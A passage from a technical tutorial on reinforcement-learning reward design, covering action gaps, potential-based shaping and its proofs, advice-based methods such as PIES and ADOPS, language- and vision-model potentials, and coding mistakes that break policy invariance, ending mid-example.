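Many rewards have the same optimal policy, so a designer can choose the one that is easiest to learn from. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, do this with a linear programme, a standard method for finding the best numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. The designer supplies a target policy, meaning the best action in every state, and the programme chooses rewards between −1 and 1 to:

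maximise δ, subject to Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ for every state s and every other action a

Q is the value of taking one action and then following the target policy, so the largest possible δ is the smallest action gap in the task. With a wider gap, small errors in the agent's estimates are less likely to make it rank the wrong action first. The programme also imposes the same conditions with a lower discount factor, so that the agent can act well without looking as far ahead.

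Their method doesn't take rankings, but a designer could add a condition for each lower place in the ranking, such as Q(s, wait) ≥ Q(s, left) + δ. The conditions would remain linear as long as Q is calculated for an agent that follows the top-ranked actions afterwards. The designer would still need the best action in every state and a model of where each action leads.

Sowerby and colleagues tested three rewards on a chain of 60 states with γ at 0.95:

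| Reward | Smallest action gap |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 |
| −1 for every step | 0.0485 |
| Both, as chosen by the linear programme | 0.0509 |

Agents learned faster with the step penalty or both rewards than with the goal reward alone. The smallest gap in the corridor follows the same pattern, at 0.081 with the reward of 1 for entering G, 0.81 with a reward of −1 for every other move, and 0.891 with both.

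A 1993 result cited by Sowerby and colleagues helps explain this. If all of an agent's estimates start at 0 and it receives no reward until it reaches the goal, it wanders at random, and its learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. If every step carries a penalty, actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it searches more systematically, and the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

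In a small grid world with lava, the programme also improved slightly on the textbook reward. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's top-valued action matched the target policy 88,364 times, compared with 83,666 under the textbook reward. Rewarding more states didn't always help. On the chain, giving the same reward at every intermediate goal slowed learning compared with giving none, while a reward that rose towards the goal sped it up. A reward that differed in every state but had an action gap near 0 did much worse. These were small tasks with a known target policy and mainly one learning algorithm, so the results are better evidence for wide action gaps than for using a linear programme with real rankings.

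### Advantages as the whole reward

If there is no task reward, the designer might use the normalised scores alone as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines how programs often do something similar by accident. Most programs are designed as if people compare short runs by total reward. If people actually compare them by regret, the program learns an approximation of the optimal advantages and then uses it as the reward.

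With exact advantages, this mistake doesn't change the optimal policies. The best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn a negative reward, so the highest possible return from any state is 0. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward, and the agent can choose correctly without looking ahead, whatever discount factor is used in training.

The paper uses this result to reinterpret how chatbots are trained on human comparisons. The state is the conversation so far, and the actions are possible replies. Developers have typically fitted a reward to the comparisons and then treated each reply as a separate task, which amounts to setting γ to 0. That is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because a reply affects the rest of the conversation, but if the scores are advantages, the reply with the highest score is the best one for any γ.

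Fitted scores are only approximate, however, and the top score in a state is rarely exactly 0.

**Example – Scores that are slightly too high**

Suppose every advantage in the corridor is too high by 0.12. An agent in C then gets 0.12 for entering G. With the correct advantages, never finishing would give it a total of −1, but the extra 0.12 on every move adds 1.2, which raises the total to 0.2. Because this is more than 0.12, the agent stays away from the goal.

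The limit is about 0.111. An agent that simply took the top-scored action would still go right in every cell.

The researchers found the same problem in randomly generated grid worlds without discounting, using simulated preferences. In 1,080 runs, they compared an agent that took the top-scored action with one that trained on the scores as rewards. Performance differed in only 75 runs. The researchers expected the difference to depend on the most rewarding loop, where a loop is a path that returns to its starting state. An agent that trains on the scores never finishes if that loop's total reward is positive and always finishes if it is negative. The sign of the total explained 73 of the 75 differences.

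Subtracting the top score in each state solved the problem, and the two agents then performed identically in 90 grid worlds. But the paper advises against this in general, because people may be judging reward, in which case the subtraction could change the optimal policies. It prefers to add training examples of what happens after an episode ends, all with a reward of 0. This moved the top scores closer to 0 but not all the way.

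That objection is weaker for action rankings, because the designer can ask explicitly about the long-term result of each action. But if every state has reliable scores, the agent can just take the top-scored action, so converting scores into rewards is more useful when only some states have scores.

### Treating means as ends

Subtracting the top score in each state also prevents a more serious failure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that mix what people want with the steps that lead to it. Their example has three states and never ends:

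| State | True reward per step | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Goes to the intermediate state with probability ε, otherwise stays | Stays |
| Intermediate state | −1 | Goes to the goal | Stays |
| Goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The agent should maximise its average reward per step. If ε is 0.01 and M is 100, an agent that always moves averages 0.97. This is the best possible result, because after each visit to the goal the agent has to wait about 100 steps for another chance. The worst is −1, which the agent gets if it stays in the intermediate state forever.

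Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. Staying there then earns 1 on every step, while always moving averages 0.99. Although the mistake is tiny compared with M, the best policy under this reward is the worst one under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing in any fixed share of the state value, however small, causes this failure if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

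Their second result applies directly to action rankings. They assume that a person compares two one-step moves from the same state, judging each by the value of the state it leads to. The program incorrectly models people as judging by reward alone, and it assigns one reward to each state. With unlimited data that links all the states, the learned reward then equals the state value plus a constant.

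In the example with M at 100, the learned rewards would be about 0, 97 and 99. They rank the moves correctly, because going to the goal scores higher than staying in the intermediate state. But an agent that maximises them settles in the intermediate state, where it receives a reward of 97 on every step. In the extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²) ÷ (1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 here.

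The result on advantages differs because the program there subtracts the value of the starting state, so an agent gains nothing by staying somewhere promising. When the reward equals the state value, the agent collects reward just for being there. To prevent this, the designer has to subtract the top score separately in each state. Subtracting 97 from every reward wouldn't help, because it would lower every policy's average by the same amount.

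Marklund and colleagues connect this to a 2018 experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback and had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent ended up staying on the top rung indefinitely.

They expect the failure in tasks where the agent can visit the most rewarding states only rarely but can easily return to a useful state whose own reward is low. They have proved it only for the three-state example, though, and acknowledge that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real tasks.

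### What a reward can express

The inverse Bellman reward also shows that a reward function can express any combination of action rankings across states, provided that it can depend on the action as well as the state. The designer can choose any scores that match the rankings, including equal scores for ties, and the formula gives a reward under which those scores are the optimal action values.

A reward that depends only on the state is more limited. If one move from B to C crosses the flower bed and another goes around it, such a reward can't rank one above the other unless the state records what happened to the flowers. Sowerby and colleagues' linear programme has this limit because it assigns rewards only to states.

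Some goals cannot be expressed even with rewards for state–action pairs. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove this in the appendix to *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They describe a task by listing the acceptable policies, and ask whether some Markov reward makes exactly those policies best. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses different actions in the two states.

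**Example – One bottle from two shelves**

A robot passes two shelves and should take a bottle from exactly one of them, no matter which. Its state records where it is but not whether it already has a bottle.

If "take, then leave" and "leave, then take" are both optimal, then taking and leaving must both be optimal at each shelf. "Take, then take" and "leave, then leave" are then optimal too, so no reward makes only the two acceptable policies optimal.

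Rankings within each state have the same limit, because the best action at the second shelf depends on what the robot did at the first. In this example, the designer can fix this by adding "has a bottle" to the state. The ranker can then rank leaving first if the robot has a bottle and taking first if it doesn't. For finite tasks, Abel and colleagues also give an efficient linear-programming algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

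*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a different counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, so no reward can make one better than the other from the starting state. In the corridor, this applies to two agents that start in A and always go left there, even if they would act differently in C. A ranking in C avoids the problem because it compares the two actions from C.

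Another option is to give each move several separate rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards can always describe a set of deterministic policies, which choose one fixed action in each state. This would cover the two shelves without changing the state, but the paper gives no algorithm for checking its general conditions.

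## Shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged

Penalties on lower-ranked actions are safe only if the ranker has put an optimal action first. Potential-based shaping doesn't require this, so it suits a designer who trusts the task reward but isn't sure about the ranker. It is difficult to apply to action rankings, however, because its potentials are assigned to states, while an action ranking compares actions within one state.

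### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues proved that the optimal policies stay the same, whatever potentials the designer picks, if the extra reward for every move from s to s′ is:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the agent starts in s₀ and then visits s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, its extra rewards are:

- first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

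When we add these up, the terms for s₁ and s₂ cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T moves, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a run that never ends, the first term approaches 0 as T grows, because γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a run that ends, the first term is 0 if the designer gives the final state a potential of 0. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

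The same holds for action values. Whichever action the agent takes first in s, and whatever policy it follows afterwards, its run starts in s. The shaped action value Q′ is therefore:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The value of every action in s drops by the same amount, so the actions' order and the gaps between them stay the same. If actions have uncertain outcomes, the terms still cancel in every possible run, so they also cancel on average.

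**Example – Paying the agent to enter C**

The designer sets Φ(C) to 1 and all other potentials to 0. Moving from B to C then adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to the reward, and moving back adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The round trip from B adds a discounted total of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.

Entering G from C also adds a penalty of 1, which cancels the task reward. Going right in C is now worth 0 and going left is worth −0.19, so the action gap is still 0.19.

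A raw bonus of 0.9 for going right in B would instead keep the agent moving back and forth between B and C forever. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop to keep collecting its extra reward. Ng and colleagues traced such failures to extra rewards that were not potential-based.

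Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop can still earn reward under potential-based shaping. If Φ(B) is −1 and the other potentials are 0, each trip from B to C and back adds 0.19, and repeating the trip forever adds a discounted total of 1. But going straight to the goal also adds 1, so looping gives the agent no advantage.

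### What the theorem rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer assumes nothing about the task, no other extra reward for moving between states is sure to be safe. (The designer can also multiply the whole reward by a positive number, which changes no comparison.)

The side door in B shows why. A bonus of 0.1 for going right in B does no harm in the original corridor. But if the door is worth 0.95, the bonus raises the value of going right from 0.9 to 1.0, and the agent wrongly walks past the door. A bonus of 0.01 would fail in the same way with a door worth 0.905. In general, if an extra reward changes the difference in long-term value between two actions, there is a task reward for which the true difference is smaller than that change and has the opposite sign, so the agent picks the wrong action. A state potential never changes that difference, so it leaves the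 best action the same under any task reward.

Changing where moves lead can have the same effect. A penalty of 1 for going left in B is harmless while G is at the right-hand end. If G moves to the left-hand end, next to A, going left from B is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the agent does better by never finishing. The potential of 1 on C would still leave the optimal policy unchanged in this corridor. An agent that goes right from B gets 0.9 for entering C but then loses 0.1 each time it bumps into the wall there, and over time these losses cancel the 0.9.

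The earlier proof that penalties are safe at any size assumed that the designer knows which action is optimal and never penalises it. The converse applies to a designer who doesn't know this and wants one extra reward that works for every task, so the two results are consistent. Bahrpeyma notes that readers sometimes take the converse to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based, which is a stronger claim than Ng and colleagues proved. Skalse and colleagues extended Ng and colleagues' result by describing all the reward changes that preserve a particular task's optimal policies.

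### Why a state potential can't store a ranking directly

Suppose the designer wants to record that right ranks above left in B and sets Φ(B) to 5. The value of going right falls from 0.9 to −4.1 and the value of going left falls from 0.729 to −4.271, so the gap between them is still 0.171. Any choice of Φ(B) shifts both values by the same amount, so it cannot encode the ranking.

The designer can instead put potentials on the states that the actions lead to. Right leads from B to C and left leads to A, so the ranking becomes Φ(C) > Φ(A). Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from the distance to the goal, and in the corridor these reproduce all three rankings:

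| Cell | Potential | Extra reward for right | Extra reward for left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| B | −2 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −0.8 |

In every cell, the agent gets more for the better action straight away.

Because its reward depends only on states, this method can't distinguish between two moves that lead to the same cell, such as one across the flower bed and one around it. Rankings from different states can also conflict. The ranker may prefer the kitchen to the lobby at one junction but the lobby at another, because the passage from there to the kitchen is slow. No choice of potentials for the two rooms can satisfy both rankings.

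To resolve such conflicts, the designer can fit a value function to the rankings. The program assumes that the ranker judges each action by its immediate reward plus γ times the potential of the next state, so it can attribute the second ranking to the slow passage. The earlier fitting example gave a difference in score of 1.73 in B. If the ranker's β is 10, we get:

1.73 = 10 × 0.9 × (Φ(C) − Φ(A))

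Φ(C) is therefore about 0.193 higher than Φ(A), close to the true difference of 0.19 in state value. But the designer has to know β and where each action leads. Rankings in B alone also give no information about the value of B itself.

If the fit were perfect, each potential would equal V*, and the shaped reward would be:

R(s, a) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

This is the action's advantage, the same reward that ideal normalised scores would give. But here an error in the fit can't change the optimal policy.

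### Potentials for states and actions

A more direct solution is to give each action its own potential. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the shaping reward to:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The terms still cancel, but the one left over now depends on the starting action as well as the starting state, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). The amount subtracted can differ between actions in the same state, so the agent has to add Φ back to its learned values before it chooses an action, as Behboudian and colleagues explain.

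**Example – Advice that works backwards**

The ranker correctly ranks going right first in state B, and the designer sets Φ(B, right) to 0.5 and all other potentials to 0. The learned value of going right settles at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the learned value of going left settles at 0.729. An agent that picks the action with the higher learned value therefore goes left, even though the ranker's advice was correct.

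Adding Φ back gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left, so the agent goes right.

If B also has the side door worth 0.5, an agent that doesn't add Φ back keeps choosing the door, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. The agent then loses 0.4 under the task reward.

The advice has the most effect at the start. Before the agent has learned anything, both values in B are 0. Adding Φ back gives 0.5 for right and 0 for left, so the agent goes right on its first visit. As it learns, the value of going right comes to include the −0.5, which cancels the 0.5 added back, so the advice gradually stops affecting the agent's choice.

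The designer can use normalised scores as potentials without knowing where the actions lead. For example, if the ranker wrongly ranks left first and Φ(B, right) is −0.3, the learned value of going right settles at 1.2. Adding Φ back gives 0.9, so the mistake delays learning but doesn't change the final choice.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer who collects new rankings as the agent improves will want to update the potentials. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko proved that this is safe if the program uses the right version of the potential at each end of a move:

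F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Φₖ is the potential when the agent leaves s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the potential when it arrives in s′. When the agent then leaves s′, the program must subtract the same Φₖ₊₁(s′), or the terms won't cancel.

**Example – An update while the agent is in C**

Φ(C) is 1 when the agent arrives from B, so the agent gets 0.9. The program then receives new rankings and lowers Φ(C) to 0.4. If the program subtracts the old value of 1 when the agent turns back, the round trip still adds 0. If it subtracts the new value of 0.4, the agent gains 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54 from the round trip.

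According to Bahrpeyma, the proof assumes that the task stays the same and that each potential is available when the agent reaches the state. It also assumes that the potentials are bounded in a task that never ends, and that the final potential is fixed in advance, usually at 0, in a task with episodes. He warns that if the potentials depend on the agent's own value estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes those estimates and doesn't automatically hold for the original task.

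Many programs also store past moves and train on them again later. If a program updates the potential of only one of the two states in a stored move, the potentials no longer cancel. It can instead recompute both with the current potential function. Each version of the shaping reward then leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the agent is learning from a series of different rewards, and Devlin and Kudenko's proof doesn't cover how well it learns from them.

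### Turning any reward into advice

Potentials are awkward to write by hand. A teacher may find it easier to say "give the agent 0.3 for going right in B" than to choose potentials for every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for converting any such advice into potential-based shaping while the agent learns. Their program learns a potential for each state and action by treating the advice, with its sign reversed, as a reward. Once the potential has settled, it satisfies:

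Φ(s, a) = −(advice reward) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice reward, so the potential-based shaping reward equals the reward the teacher asked for.

The agent still has to add Φ back before choosing. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that it need only add the initial potential, so it can skip this step if every potential starts at 0. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this is wrong because the initial potential is correct only for the agent's first move. After that, the agent has to add the current one. Otherwise, it ends up training on the raw advice reward. In the corridor, an agent with a settled bonus of 0.3 for going right in B would then never enter G.

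They confirmed the error in a grid of four cells with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the best route, even when they made the agent explore more, but the corrected version found it. With good advice, however, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They explain that the potentials keep falling as the agent learns the advice, so it adds back a lower potential than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the actions the teacher recommended.

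Their replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the task reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and, separately, a long-term value H from the advice. (They store H with the opposite sign.) It then chooses the action with the highest:

Q(s, a) + ξ · H(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. From then on, the agent uses only Q.

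**Example – Outliving bad advice**

The teacher wrongly advises a reward of 0.3 for going left in B. With accurate estimates, going right has a total of 0.9 and going left has 0.729 + 0.3ξ, so the agent goes left as long as ξ is above 0.57. If ξ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 100 episodes, the agent follows the bad advice in B for about the first 43.

In tests by Behboudian and colleagues, agents with PIES recovered from bad advice and learned faster with good advice, including in a 20 × 20 grid and in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. However, they chose how fast ξ fell according to the quality of the advice. In the four-cell grid, ξ fell over 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good. This requires knowing the quality of the advice beforehand, and a designer who knew that the advice was bad wouldn't use it. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating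 External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises a similar objection, that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and stop using good advice too early.

### Correcting only the harmful part of a reward

PIES protects the optimal policy by eventually removing all the advice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the extra reward and correcting it only where it would change which action is best. The method, ADOPS, keeps separate value estimates for the task reward (Q_E and V_E) and the extra reward (V_I), and adds a correction F₂ to the extra reward F.

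If the action is worse than the current policy under the task reward (Q_E < V_E):

F₂ = min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F − ε)

Otherwise:

F₂ = max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F)

ε is a tiny positive number that prevents ties. The first formula lowers the reward for a bad action if the extra reward would make it look at least as good as the policy. The second raises the reward for a good action if the extra reward would make it look bad.

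**Example – Repairing the bonus of 0.3**

The designer again pays 0.3 for going right in B. We use the ideal version of ADOPS, which knows the optimal values.

Turning back in C loses 0.19 of task value but lets the agent collect the bonus again one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. ADOPS therefore subtracts just over 0.08 for turning back. The other five moves in the corridor need no correction.

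Starting from B, going to the goal is worth 1.2 and shuttling is worth slightly less than 1.2, so the agent goes to G.

The total extra reward here depends on what the agent does, which never happens with potential-based shaping. Forbes and colleagues prove that some safe extra rewards have no potential-based form. Their counterexample is an extra reward equal to the task reward, which doubles every value and so falls under the exception Ng and colleagues had already made for positive multiples. The bonus in B is more informative because ADOPS uses the task's values to compute a correction that would be wrong in another task.

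The optimal values are usually unavailable, so the practical version uses estimates for the agent's current policy. Its proof assumes that training ends only in "stable" policies. Roughly, a policy is unstable if changing one action in one state would give a policy that is clearly better under any mix of the two. Forbes and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for any competent learning algorithm. Accurate estimates are harder to guarantee. In the corridor, an agent that has never reached G estimates every task value as 0, so the estimates ADOPS uses don't yet show that going left is worse.

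They tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents rarely score without an extra reward for exploring. All the agents used random network distillation (RND), which rewards them for reaching unfamiliar screens. The table compares several corrections with plain RND. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good.

| Method | Treatment of the exploration reward | Final score compared with plain RND |
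|---|---|---|
| PBIM | Takes all of it back at the end of the episode | Never scored |
| GRM | Takes each reward back one step later | Lower (p = 0.009 and 0.031 for two versions) |
| PIES | Reduces it to 0 by halfway through training | Lower, but not conclusively (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | Corrects it from the start | Higher on average |
| ADOPES | Phases the ADOPS correction in during training | Higher (p = 0.038) |

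PBIM failed because of discounting. To cancel a reward from the start of a 4,500-step episode with γ at 0.99, PBIM has to subtract more than 10¹⁹ times that reward at the end. The agents responded by standing still. PIES did well at first, but as the exploration reward approached 0, its score dropped and never recovered.

All three versions of ADOPS in the study clearly beat PIES, but their advantage over plain RND is less certain. It was measured in one game with 20 runs per method, and a p-value of 0.038 isn't strong evidence when a study makes several comparisons. The tests also used an exploration reward rather than one from a ranker, so they don't show that ADOPS would help with action rankings, although the method accepts any extra reward.

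### Why the guarantee doesn't promise faster learning

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping does the same job as choosing the agent's initial estimates. Suppose one agent starts with all estimates at 0 and receives the shaping reward. Another receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in s. In Q-learning, the size of the first agent's update is proportional to:

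R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q′(s′, ·) − Q′(s, a)

For the second agent, it is proportional to:

R + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

If Q = Q′ + Φ before the move, these two expressions are equal, so the relation still holds afterwards. After the same moves, the agents' estimates therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s). The agents also behave the same way if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, because the estimates for both actions there shift by the same amount. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, where updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for other states.

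Setting Φ(C) to 1 is therefore the same as starting the agent with an estimate of 1 for both actions in C. The first time it steps from B to C, it raises its estimate for going right in B towards 0.9, before it has reached the goal. With a bad potential, the initial estimates mislead the agent.

**Example – An unchanged optimum that the agent never finds**

The designer sets Φ(A) to 1 and the other potentials to 0. Going right in A gives a reward of −1, and bumping into the wall gives −0.1. The agent starts each episode in A, with all estimates initially 0. It always takes the action with the highest estimate and replaces an estimate completely after each move.

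Once the agent has tried going right, its estimate for that action is −1. Its estimate for hitting the wall falls to −0.19, −0.271 and so on but never reaches −1, so the agent keeps hitting the wall whenever it is in A.

Going right is still optimal, and an agent that sometimes moves at random would eventually learn this.

Bahrpeyma cites studies of when shaping helps. Work from 2003 links faster learning to fewer decisions between an action and an informative reward, and a 2022 analysis proves that certain shaping choices reduce the experience an agent needs. Neither gives a general guarantee. In a 2025 experiment, adding the same constant to every potential improved learning in neural-network agents, even though in the basic theory this only shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

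### Potentials from language and vision-language models

The idea of building potentials from rankings predates these models. *Unconventional Formats of Background Knowledge from Human Teacher in Reward Shaping* argued that constantly asking people for numerical rewards is burdensome. A 2017 paper, *Potential Based Reward Shaping Using Learning to Rank*, used human input to rank states and built the potential function from that ranking. Two projects from 2026 ask models for the judgements instead of people.

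In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress towards the current one from 0 to 1. They multiply the score by a constant and use the result as the potential. They argue that wrong scores can slow learning but can't change the optimal policy.

They checked this on a three-state task with four sets of potentials, some 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward. The same policy was best every time. With every potential set to 1, the optimal value fell from 0.9 to 0.71. Under the theorem it should have fallen by 1, to −0.1, but they had also given the final state a potential of 1, which added back 0.81 after discounting. This didn't change which policy was best because the task has only one final state.

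The shaping formula has a more serious problem with subgoals. It uses the old subgoal to score both ends of a move, so the terms don't cancel when the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent completes "reach B", which scores 1 and earns 0.9 after discounting. The next subgoal is "reach G", for which B scores only 0.3. Leaving B then subtracts 0.3 instead of 1, so the agent keeps 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63 for completing the subgoal. If the model generates an unnecessary subgoal, this reward could make a detour worthwhile. Using the new subgoal in the arrival term would fix the problem.

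Hounwanou and colleagues don't claim that their method speeds up learning. They tested the planner separately on 20 small grid tasks, where its plans covered 54.8% of the human-written subgoals.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) provides better evidence on speed. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, receives two images of a simulated robot arm and a description of the goal, then picks the image that is closer to the goal. From these choices, the program fits a score to each image with the Bradley–Terry model, maps the score to the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses it as the potential. The upper limit keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so the agent still gains by reaching the goal.

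These are rankings of states, but a designer could use action rankings in the same way by comparing the images that follow each action.

They compared this with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the fitted score directly as a reward, here added to the task reward. Each method had five runs per task:

| Task | Correct labels | Score used as a potential | Score used as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
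| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster than the task reward alone | Similar improvement |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Button press | 59.4% | Faster, and better than a hand-written reward | Interfered with learning |
| Window open | 54.7% | Faster | Similar improvement |

Always choosing the same image would be right 49.5% of the time, so even fairly poor labels were useful. The model Ovis2, used in four of the tasks, chose the second image in over 80% of comparisons, regardless of the order in which the program showed the images. On two further tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, its labels were no better than chance. The potential still helped slightly on these two tasks, but the direct reward led to lower returns than the task reward alone.

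Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program that gave wrong labels at a chosen rate, and ran each setting 20 times on the door task. Agents learned clearly faster when at least 60% of the labels were correct. When fewer than half were correct, agents tended to start more slowly than those with no labels. Even when every label was wrong, the agents learned to open the door and eventually did better than agents with the task reward alone. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the wrong potentials may have made the agents explore more.

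## Where the guarantee fails in practice, and tests that show it

The shaping theorem holds because the extra rewards add up to the same total whatever the agent does. Ordinary programming decisions can make that total depend on the agent's actions without causing an error message. The agent still trains and its reward still rises, so the designer may not notice until someone watches its behaviour.

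### Final states with a potential

After an episode of T moves, the shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent can influence both. Müller and Kudenko credit a 2017 paper by Grześ with the rule that every final state must have a potential of 0. Bahrpeyma calls this convention sufficient, since the proof only needs a final term that doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

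**Example – A trap that beats the goal**

Cell B now has a trapdoor that ends the episode with a task reward of 0. The designer uses a neural network to learn potentials from rankings. The network has no data on the trapdoor and happens to give it a potential of 2. All other potentials are 0.

Falling through the trapdoor earns 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 in shaping. These are the values of the two endings:

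| Starting cell | Going to G | Going to the trap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 1.62 |

The agent prefers the trap everywhere, even in C, where it has to turn back one step short of the goal.

The symptom is a shaped return of 1.62 from A, twice the most that the task can pay, with a task return of 0.

Shaping can also fail in a task with only one ending. If Φ(G) is −2 and the other potentials are 0, entering G from C earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Never finishing earns 0, so the agent avoids G.

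Time limits also end episodes. Suppose Φ(C) is 3 and the program stops every episode after three moves. An agent that goes straight from A to G earns 0.81. An agent that bumps into the wall once and then goes right twice is in C when time runs out. It earns 0.729 × 3, or about 2.19, because the episode stops before it leaves C, when the shaping would subtract that amount.

To fix this, the shaping code should set the potential to 0 whenever an episode ends, whatever the network outputs. Müller and Kudenko define their learned potential this way. The same rule applies at a time limit that is part of the task. If the limit is there only for convenience in training, the program should instead estimate the value of the last state as if the episode continued, and the leftover term then cancels.

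The proof in *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on machine learning for chip design, misses this condition. Its agent places components on an empty layout. The paper restates the theorem for any potential, but also notes that the shaping total depends on the final layout. The agent chooses that layout, so unless all finished layouts have the same potential, the shaping favours some over others. This may well help, because the potential is meant to correlate with the simulator's reward, but policy invariance is no longer guaranteed.

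### A different discount factor in the shaping code

A programmer may leave γ out of the shaping formula and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). We can split this difference into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is the correct shaping reward. The remaining term is a bonus that the agent gets every time it arrives in s′, and nothing cancels it. If γ is 0.9 and Φ(C) is 3, the agent gets an extra 0.3 each time it arrives in C, which is the same harmful bonus as in the first section.

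**Example – Turning back one step from the goal**

With undiscounted differences and Φ(C) = 3, an agent in C that enters G earns 1 − 3 = −2.

If it instead shuttles between C and B forever, its rewards alternate between −3 and +3, starting with −3. The discounted total is −3 ÷ 1.9, or about −1.58, so turning back is better.

With the correct formula, entering G is still worth −2, but turning back is worth at most −2.19.

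The shuttle earns more than entering G whenever Φ(C) exceeds (1 + γ) ÷ γ times the reward at G. This limit is 2.11 when γ is 0.9 and 2.01 when γ is 0.99, so a discount factor close to 1 does little to prevent the shuttle. If the agent could also wait in C, the limit would be 1, because waiting earns 0 and entering G earns 1 − Φ(C).

Negative potentials turn the bonus into a penalty. With the distance-based potentials from the previous section, each arrival in C subtracts an extra 0.1 from the return. A side door in B worth 0.85 would then rank above going to the goal, because the goal's value in the comparison falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

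If the learner discounts future rewards but the shaping code uses undiscounted differences of positive potentials, the agent can linger near the goal until the time limit. The fault can also stay hidden until someone scales the potentials up. The shaping code should read γ from the learner's settings instead of having its own value. In language model training, developers often set γ to 1, which makes undiscounted differences correct.

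### Old shaping rewards in the agent's memory

If a program stores a shaping reward with each move in the agent's replay memory (past moves the agent trains on again), new rankings will change the potentials but not the stored rewards.

**Example – Rankings revised halfway through**

Every episode starts in B. The ranker first places the goal beyond A, so Φ(A) is 1 and the other potentials are 0. Going left in B earns 0.9, and going right in A earns −1. When the ranker corrects this mistake, Φ(A) becomes 0 and both moves earn 0.

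Before the correction, the agent usually went left from B and stayed in A, so its memory holds many old copies of "left in B" but few of "right in A". Suppose 60% of the stored copies of "left in B" and 20% of those of "right in A" still have their old rewards.

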